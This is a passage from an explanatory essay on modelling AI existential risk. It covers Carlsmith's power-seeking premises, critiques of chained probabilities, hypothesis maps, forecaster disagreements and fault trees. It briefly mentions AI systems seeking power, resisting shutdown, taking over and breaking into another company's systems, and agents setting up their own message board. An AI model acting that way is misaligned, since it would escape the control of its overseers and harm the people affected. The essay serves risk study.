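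Multiplication still works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. When the first step happens, the chance that systems are hard to control rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance of the second step is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. The same method gives 89% for the third step and about 90% for each of the last three. The product of 50%, 82%, 89%, 90%, 90% and 90% is 27%, the correct answer.

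People find this sort of adjustment difficult. Pilditch cites experiments in which people both overestimated and underestimated the effect of dependence between pieces of evidence, so an analyst can't fix the problem by always adjusting in the same direction.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents these relations as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The variables that point to a given variable are called its parents, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In the example, arrows run from the unknown fact to each of the six steps, and from each step to the disaster.

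The table for the unknown fact holds one number, 50%, and the table for each of the six steps holds two, 90% and 10%. These 13 numbers replace a list of 128 probabilities, one for every combination of the fact and the steps. Fewer numbers are enough because the network has no arrows between the steps, which assumes that the steps are independent once the fact is known. If they are not, the network gives the wrong answer. Software can also use the network in reverse, for example to calculate how much the probability that systems are hard to control should rise if the first step occurs.

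A network's arrows show which variables depend on which, and its tables show how variables interact. In a network for the staircase lamp, an arrow runs from each switch to the lamp, and no arrow connects the two switches. The lamp's table has four rows, one for each combination of switch positions. The lamp has a 100% chance of being on when the switches match and a 0% chance when they differ.

Each yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a variable's table, so a variable with ten such parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, one for each combination. An expert who spent one minute on each entry would need 17 hours to fill in the table. Analysts often use a shortcut called a noisy-OR, in which each cause that is present has its own separate chance of producing the outcome. Ten causes then require only ten numbers. Three causes with a 30% chance each would together produce the outcome 1 − 0.7³ = 66%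 of the time. A noisy-OR can't represent the lamp, because one switch can cancel the effect of the other.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021). It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

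| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
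| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure how to assess the difficulty of building safe systems. He expected that giving a system exactly the right objectives would be very hard. But developers might only need to prevent it from seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and ordinary testing should expose many failures before release. He also thought the world would probably see smaller accidents before a trillion-dollar one and might respond to them. Even $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of defeating humanity.

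He rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had never claimed much precision. When he used low or high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

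*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes software that uses language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks. Meyer says this takes minutes instead of weeks, but calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. The person building a network must specify what happens when a premise is false. Carlsmith's product of probabilities leaves those cases out, which amounts to assuming that none of them ends in catastrophe.

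### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that long chains of probabilities tend to produce answers that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes three reasons Yudkowsky gives for the error.

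One problem is that people don't update far enough on the earlier stages. Silver should have estimated Trump's chances in the later contests by imagining that Trump had already won the earlier ones, which would have shown that Silver had misjudged the voters. Even people who know this rule find it hard to learn as much from an imagined surprise as from a real one. In the six-step example, suppose a forecaster moves only halfway from 50% to the correct figure at each later step. The forecaster would use 66% for the second step and about 70% for each of the rest, and would get 8% instead of 27%.

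Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities. If someone divides a near certainty into ten stages and is unwilling to give any of them more than 90%, the product is at most 35%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that the list of stages may leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

Yudkowsky had used as an especially bad example one of Kaufman's own calculations, which estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that he had multiplied conditional probabilities and saw only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that imagined surprises are hard to learn from, and admitted that the vague "other" categories in his first version had added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he defended the method, pointing out that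 businesses routinely estimate how many people will buy a product by multiplying the shares who complete each stage of the process. In his experience this works much better than guessing the total. Businesses can measure each stage, however, while nobody has observed the later stages of an AI catastrophe, so the businesses' success supports multiplying probabilities more than it supports the estimates Carlsmith had to multiply.

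Carlsmith acknowledged the possible biases in his report. To test for them, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because he already knew the longer version's answer and had tried to make his numbers consistent. He also argued that a short list of premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

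A better test is to have someone else assign probabilities to the short version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

Soares's estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Only a factor of 1.3 comes from the premise about whether people will be able to build the systems by 2070. If people can build them by then, Carlsmith's figures imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90%. Both used three stages, so the number of stages can't explain the gap, though Carlsmith's habit of thinking in six stages may have influenced his figures. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people could recover from failure.

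### Routes outside the chain

The complaint about missing routes is correct, though limited. Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there is little to gain. AI systems that lack one of the three properties might also seek power.

How much risk these routes add depends on which premise they bypass. Suppose there is still a 10% chance that somebody builds the systems when incentives are weak, and that Carlsmith's later estimates still apply. This adds 0.13 percentage points to his total. Deleting the premise about incentives would raise the total only to 6.4%. Deleting the premise that safe systems are difficult to build would raise it to 12.8%, even if we generously assume that the later steps would be just as likely if safety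 were easy. Neither omission comes close to explaining Soares's 77%.

Adding routes can also push an estimate too high. The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* calls this the reverse of the error Yudkowsky described. If a writer lists ten routes to disaster, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. But suppose every route requires the AI to have harmful aims, which has a 20% chance, and each route then has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of disaster is only about 20%.

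Assuming independence can understate the chance of either survival or catastrophe, depending on how the question is worded. If survival requires solving six problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved, treating them as independent gives a 26% chance of survival. If catastrophe requires six failures, each with an 80% chance of happening, the same calculation gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. Counting the items on a list can't show which things must all happen, because that depends partly on how the world works.

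### Froolow's reanalysis

Carlsmith used one number for each premise. In the 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist who posts as Froolow replaced these numbers with distributions and argued that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was probably much lower than most people in the field believed. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote his report, hosts a copy of the essay under the name Bates.

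The data came from 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. They gave probabilities for a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. Bates wanted the risk if advanced AI is invented, so left out the premise about whether it will be, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. Multiplying the typical answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%.

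Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent at random for the first step, another for the second and so on, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The results tend to be low because one very low answer makes the whole product small, and no answer can exceed 100% to make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

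The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each of the 5,000 results to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root of the product and converts the answer back to a probability. This average gives great weight to very low results. For results of 0.1% and 50%, it is about 3%, whereas the ordinary mean is about 25%. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was 9.65%.

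Several readers objected that the ordinary mean is the right one here. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine has a 1% or a 49% chance of failing. On average, 25% of such machines will fail, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would lose money. Bates replied that both averages were defensible and that the distribution mattered more than either. But Bates described the simulations as worlds that people might be living in, and the chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is the ordinary mean. A geometric mean may still be a good way to pool several people's forecasts of one event, and one reader cited two large comparisons in which it did better than the ordinary mean.

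Readers also criticised the random mixing of answers, which treats a person's views on different steps as unrelated. One reader imagined two forecasters, one giving every step 10% and the other giving every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, and the ordinary mean of these is 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%. This is almost the same mistake as ignoring the unknown fact in the example with six steps. In response to such criticism, Bates recalculated the averages, keeping each person's answers together.

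| How Bates combined the answers | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen respondent for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers make the rows slightly unequal, but mixing seems to have nearly halved the ordinary mean. That mean can be found without simulation, because the average product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 9.74%, which differs from the simulated figure mainly because of the missing answers and chance.

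When another reader asked about the most extreme answers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth for each step. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers had a large effect on the headline figure. The calculation also treats the spread of opinion among 42 volunteers as a measure of uncertainty about the world. It supports the claim that a risk calculated by multiplying probabilities has a lopsided distribution, but not that the field had overestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

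### When the spread matters

Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. If there is an even chance of 10 billion civilisations or none, an empty sky is unsurprising, even though the average is 5 billion. The observer wants to know the chance of seeing none, which the average doesn't show. In a calculation of AI risk, the average is itself the chance of catastrophe. If there is an even chance that the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%, which is all someone needs to place a single bet.

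The spread matters when people can learn something before they act. The earlier safeguard, which costs 1 unit a year and halves the chance of losing 1,000, breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.2%. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.4% or 0.6%. The safeguard is worth buying in both cases, so nobody should pay to find out which is true. Now suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0 or 1%. The average is still 0.5%, and buying the safeguard without research gains 1.5 units on average. A buyer who first learned the true figure would buy only if it was 1%, gaining 4 units half of the time and nothing otherwise. That is an average gain of 2 units, so the research is worth up to 0.5 units.

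Dependence between losses matters when one large loss is worse than many small ones. If each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of losing 1 unit, the expected total is 1 unit whether the losses are independent or all happen together. But an insurer that covers all 100 firms with reserves of 20 units is almost perfectly safe if the losses are independent, and has a 1% chance of going bankrupt if they all happen together.

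Bates recommended more research into whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power, because answers to that question separated low-risk from high-risk simulations more than any others did. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failing to contain it at about three in four, while other respondents put it at about one in two. This shows where opinions differ, but research is useful only if it can produce an answer that could change what people do.

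A decision-maker can check the second condition with Carlsmith's figures. Suppose a policy is worth adopting only if the risk is above 3.5%. Lowering the last premise from 95% to 80% leaves the risk at 4.3%, so the policy is still worth adopting. Lowering the probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 20% reduces the risk to 2.6% and reverses the decision. Neither lowering the first premise from 65% to 50% nor lowering the second from 80% to 65% reverses the decision by itself. Making both changes does, because the risk falls to 3.2%, but a decision-maker who tested the premises one at a time would miss this.

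## Maps of hypotheses and disagreements

Carlsmith and Soares differed most over how hard it is to make powerful AI systems safe, but their probabilities alone don't explain why. Someone might think it is hard because they expect progress to be too sudden for developers to learn from small failures, or because they think training tends to give systems aims that nobody chose. A map of hypotheses breaks a disputed premise into the questions behind it and shows how the answer to one affects the answers to others.

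To make a map, an analyst lists the hypotheses, draws arrows from each one to the others it bears on, and marks the cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute, so one person's crux may not matter to another. If the analyst adds probabilities, the map becomes a Bayesian network.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) presents an influential early map of this kind. It defines alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, or at least try to. The map phrases 15 hypotheses as questions and links them to arguments, failure scenarios and research approaches. Some arrows are labelled "yes" or "no", and others are labelled "defer", for readers who think a question is still too unclear to answer.

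Researchers disagree about whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent with open-ended goals. Some expect this because such agents would be more useful. Others expect a collection of specialised AI services, since engineers usually build complicated things out of separate parts. People who expect a single agent have more reason to fear a system that resists correction, and to want something close to a proof of safety before anyone runs it, while those who expect separate services have more reason to rely on trial and error. A dispute about research methods could therefore come from an unnoticed disagreement about what kind of machine will be built.

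The arrows represent "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical proofs, and have no numbers showing how strong each relation is. Two people can therefore accept every arrow and still reach opposite conclusions. The reasons behind an arrow can also be forgotten. When a reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to people losing out economically, the reply was that the original reason was no longer certain after a few months.

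### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

A larger team extended this diagram in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, Manheim (2021) says the project aims to build a software model that could help people explore the arguments and make plans. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and outside researchers volunteered.

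The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which roughly means machines that can do nearly all the economically important mental work people do. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, goes through the modules, or groups of related questions, in roughly this order:

| Module | What it covers | What it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What evolution and other comparisons suggest about how hard it is to increase intelligence | Paths to HLMI, takeoff |
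| Paths to HLMI | Which technologies could produce it, given progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI research | Takeoff, failure modes |
| Takeoff | How quickly abilities and the economy grow around and after HLMI | Failure modes |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training produces systems that pursue aims of their own | Misalignment |
| Safety agendas | Whether research can align systems in advance or allow people to correct them later | Misalignment |
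| Failure modes | Takeover by misaligned systems, or a gradual loss of control | The map's final results |

The team built the map in Analytica, a program in which users draw variables as ovals and connect them with arrows. An arrow means that two variables are dependent, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but holding the needle up won't stop the rain. The map can show what people should believe after learning something. Predicting what an action would achieve requires arrows that stand for causes, and only some of the map's arrows do.

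The arrows also never form a loop, so the map can't directly show feedback, such as progress in AI attracting investment that speeds up further progress. An analyst could represent feedback by giving each year its own set of variables, but this would make the map much larger.

For the takeoff module, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) divides the argument about "fast" and "slow" progress into four questions. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. It summarises the views of Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic as follows.

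| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will abilities jump around HLMI even without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow? | Ever faster, with little gradual build-up | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
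| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking only "fast or slow?" would put Yudkowsky at one end and the sceptic at the other, with Christiano and Hanson somewhere unclear in between. The table shows that Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about the feedback loop but expects a more gradual build-up and many competing systems. Hanson expects no such loop, but the economy he describes would still grow far faster than any in history.

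### One path through the map

A path from the speed of progress to a disaster might begin in the module on analogies, with the question of whether intelligence stays fairly easy to improve beyond the human level. If it does, an intelligence explosion is more likely, and so is a decisive strategic advantage, in which one system or a coalition gains enough power to dominate the rest of the world. If that system is misaligned, the path ends in takeover. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) treats such outcomes as "points of no return" and does not model the catastrophe itself.

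The effect of the first question depends on every arrow after it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an intelligence explosion is 60% if intelligence stays easy to improve and 10% if it doesn't. The chance that somebody gains a decisive advantage is 40% with an explosion and 5% without one. The system in question has a 30% chance of being misaligned, whatever happened earlier. Suppose also that two people agree on these numbers but disagree about whether intelligence stays easy to improve.

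| Probability | Person who says 90% | Person who says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 55% | 15% |
| Decisive advantage | 24% | 10% |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | 7.3% | 3.1% |

They began 80 percentage points apart and ended 4.2 points apart. On a single path, the final gap is the opening gap multiplied by the difference each arrow makes, which here is 80 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.3 = 4.2. Even a fiercely debated question therefore tends to have little effect on the result if it is several steps back.

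Slower progress also doesn't remove all the risk. Cottier, Eth and Martin include a second failure mode, in which many systems gradually gain influence until people lose control, though no single system has a decisive advantage. If a misaligned system has a 20% chance of leading to this outcome when no system gains such an advantage, the two totals become 11.8% and 8.5%. Most of the risk then comes from assumptions that the two people share.

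The real map has more connections than this. Sudden progress would also leave people less time to correct mistakes, which would make misalignment more likely, and the opening question affects several modules. So the full effect could be considerably larger than the effect along a single path.

### From the map to numbers

The MTAIR team planned to collect probabilities from experts and let users replace them with their own. The software would then run many random trials, choosing an answer to each question according to its probability and counting how often each failure occurred. In 2021 this was still largely a plan, and the 2022 report describes an initial version of the software that can incorporate probabilities. For a map with 100 yes-or-no questions and three arrows leading into each, every expert would need to supply 800 probabilities.

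The project later built a much smaller model by putting Carlsmith's premises into the same software, along with estimates from experts who had reviewed his report. Their median chance of catastrophe was 9.15%. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, the project used Carlsmith's argument as its "inside view", an estimate made by working through the steps of a particular mechanism. The model combines this with an "outside view" drawn from broad comparisons, such as what happened to other species once humans became the most powerful one.

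The user decides how much each view counts. For example, if Carlsmith's argument gives 9%, the comparisons give 1%, and the argument gets three times the weight, the weighted average is 7%. With the weights reversed, it is 3%. The model does not determine the right weights, so two people who agree on every other number can still get different answers.

### Extracting maps from texts

Meyer built software to automate this work. It first turns a text into an outline that shows which claims support which, then finds the probabilities and adds them to the outline.

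Suppose an article argues that rushed testing and fierce competition both make accidents more likely. The outline would place the accident at the top with the two causes beneath it. The network would need four probabilities for the accident, one for each combination of the causes being present or absent, and the article may give none of them. If a language model guesses the missing numbers, a user needs to know which ones it guessed.

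Carlsmith's argument, one of Meyer's main test cases, is easier to extract because Carlsmith had already separated his premises and given each a probability. Success with it shows that extraction is feasible, as Meyer claims, but not how often the software would misread a looser argument. For a stronger test, several people could independently build networks from the same texts. The software would pass if its networks differed from theirs no more than theirs differed from each other.

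### Conditional trees

Researchers can also build a map by asking people what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe their method as producing simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. Experts name earlier events that would change their estimates of a distant outcome. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it.

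These answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2% and gives some warning sign a 10% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign would raise the estimate to 6.5%, its absence must lower the estimate to 1.5%, because 0.1 × 6.5% + 0.9 × 1.5% = 2%. A forecaster who says the estimate would rise whether or not the sign appears has made a mistake.

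The same numbers can be used to measure how informative a question is. The forecaster's estimate would rise by 4.5 points a tenth of the time and fall by 0.5 points otherwise, an average movement of 0.9 points. A more dramatic sign might raise the estimate to 20% but have only a 1% chance of appearing. The average movement would then be about 0.36 points, so asking about that sign would be less useful.

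McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions would be about whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average question that would resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. This is a weak benchmark, since nobody had written the popular questions for this purpose. The scores also depend on how the eight superforecasters said they would react to an outcome, and they may react differently when it happens.

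Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invited the public to answer the four most informative questions and, for each one, to estimate the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100 if the answer is yes and if it is no. Only one of those answers will turn out to be correct, so nobody can check the estimate for the other.

### An argument between worried and sceptical forecasters

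The Forecasting Research Institute used similar questions to study why the participants in its 2022 tournament had disagreed so stubbornly. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together eleven AI experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

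The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Neither group's estimates moved substantially towards the other's. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, also reports that the long-term estimates hardly changed. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so the gap does not show how divided experts are in general.

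One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's own summary, a "no" would reassure the worried group because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their estimates if they saw a real demonstration. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the evidence they wanted than any argument is, though breaking into another company's systems does not show that an AI can avoid being shut down.

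The institute expected a top crux to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a worried person gives an event a 50% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 24% if it happened and lower it to 16% if it didn't. A sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and would go from 0.1% to 1% if it happened and to zero if it didn't. The gap is now 19.9 points, and would become 23 points if the event happened and 16 if it didn't. If the event has a 30% chance, midway between their probabilities, the average gap is 18.1 points. If both people had given the event the same probability, the average gap would have stayed at 19.9 points, because each person's current estimate is already the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by that probability.

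A near-term question can therefore be expected to bring two people's views closer only if they already disagree about its answer (or if one answer would make them swap sides). In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on many predictions about AI, so there were few such questions. In the 2023 study, the worried group's best cruxes mostly concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour.

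The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as surprising. It suggests that part of the dispute is about timing. But the longer question also counted milder harms than extinction, so the longer timescale can't fully explain the narrower gap.

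### Where public debates diverge

Such a study requires opponents who will spend weeks arguing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) instead compares people who may never have met. It draws on interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. Language models broke each guest's arguments into five kinds of premise: facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. Two models did each task separately, and a third produced the final version.

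The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and 82% of the pairs were contradictory. For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, had seven disagreements. Three were fundamental: whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is a guide to a risk that allows no second chance. The other four, including a dispute about step-by-step guardrails, followed from the disagreement about gradual progress.

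Over all the contradictory pairs on existential risk, the roots divided as follows. The figures for definitions are what remains after the others.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.1% | 5.5% |

In terms of the 2003 definition of deep uncertainty, these speakers disagree mainly about the model and the probabilities, and much less about the value of the outcomes. The debate about jobs was similar, with forecasts making up nearly half the roots. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to be sure.

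The guests of one podcast do not represent everyone with a view on AI. The thousands of pairs were also built from only 193 conclusions, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this overlap, and the main pattern for existential risk held. Two doctoral students also checked the extracted arguments. In an early version, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. After the team revised the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200. However, the students compared the arguments with summaries that language models had written, so they could not catch errors in the summaries. They also did not check the later step of deciding where two arguments diverge.

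Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the five categories have no separate place for disputes about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable. His disagreement with people who fear AI is partly about how to form beliefs, as is the dispute over whether governments should use probabilities of extinction.

### Framing, omissions and agreement

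The person who draws a map chooses which questions it includes. Some experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report were reluctant to accept his division into premises, so the MTAIR model shows blanks for them. Leaving out people who reject the framework can make the group look more united than it is. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of the Forecasting Research Institute's study. It argues that people often disagree because they divide up the world differently, and that asking everyone the same conditional questions can miss this. A sceptic who thinks institutions will adapt to AI as they did to electricity may say that none of the proposed events would change their estimate much, without ever being asked about institutions. The post suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's model, which works best if the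 sceptics draw maps too.

Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Outsiders who reject that claim will not find their main objection on the diagram. A reader also pointed out that the diagram omits the misuse of AI and the question of whether developers will be careful without outside pressure. In the reply, developers' caution was accepted as a real crux. Publishing a map can therefore help fill its gaps, but only with ideas that some reader already has, so it does not protect against unawareness.

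The eight-week study found that understanding a disagreement may not reduce it. Koçak and colleagues think such understanding mainly helps observers and policymakers, who can learn which evidence would matter without converting either side. Supporters of modelling hope it can also help settle disputes, and cite a long one over what to do with disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a model of the options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan, which California then wrote into law. Those organisations were choosing between practical plans for existing structures, and they could study the costs and the surrounding marine life. People arguing about AI cannot inspect a future superintelligence in the same way, but they could still use a map to compare particular safeguards.

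## Causal models that estimate risk

A causal risk model traces one harm, such as a cyberattack on a power company, from the first event to the damage, and estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. Even a detailed map of hypotheses doesn't show how often a harm would happen. Engineers developed the main techniques for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and several groups are now adapting them to AI.

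### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to its causes, which are joined by gates. At an AND gate, the harm occurs only if every cause does, while at an OR gate any one is enough. For example, thieves might be able to steal a company's customer records only if they get into its network and the monitoring system misses them. They can get in with a stolen password or through a software flaw. If these have independent yearly chances of 10% and 5%, the OR gate puts the chance that the thieves get in at 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. If the monitoring misses 20% of break-ins, the AND gate puts the yearly chance of theft at 14.5% × 20% = 2.9%.

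The tree can also show which safeguard would help most. Halving the chance of a stolen password lowers the chance of theft to about 2%, but halving the monitoring's failure rate lowers it to 1.5%, because the monitoring covers both ways in.

An event tree starts with an initial event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. After a break-in, for example, monitoring either detects the thieves or misses them. If it detects them, the staff shut them out in time in 75% of cases and act too late in the rest.

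| What follows a break-in | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed and stopped in time | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |
| Noticed too late | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Never noticed | 0.2 | 20% |

The event tree shows that the fault tree left out the possibility that staff are slow. Including it raises the estimated share of break-ins that end in theft from 20% to 40%, which doubles the yearly chance of theft to 5.8%.

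*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. The study estimated the chance of a reactor catastrophe by combining the chances of smaller failures. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, works best when the parts fail often enough to leave records, even if the whole system rarely fails.

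Causal modelling also lets regulators set limits that nobody could test directly. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that this is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

### Failures that nobody has listed

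Both kinds of tree assume that analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. As the theft example shows, one forgotten branch can double the answer, and such omissions are much more likely with general-purpose AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts and measure how often each fails, as they can with the generators, lines and transformers of a power network. Developers also keep changing an AI system after they build it. The system may also fail in a way its designers never considered, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up their own message board.

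Tests can establish only a minimum for what a system can do, because a tester who fails to get a dangerous ability out of it may not have tried the right method.

In two 2017 papers, Barrett and Baum drew fault trees and event trees, two classical tools, for a takeover by superintelligent AI. Koessler and Schuett (2023), who cite both papers in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubt that such trees are enough on their own, since a catastrophe would involve technical faults as well as economic and political events that influence one another.

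### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and try to search the possibilities more systematically. Their assessors begin with four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. Within each category, they take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harms would become possible if everything else stayed the same. For example, they might ask what a system could do with much better knowledge of computer security but no new tools. They consider harms the system could cause by succeeding at a task, such as committing fraud, and by failing at one, such as making a wrong diagnosis. They also check whether two features would be more dangerous together.

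The assessors then trace each harm forward from the system to society and backward from society to the system. Finally, they place each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so the method favours breadth over depth.

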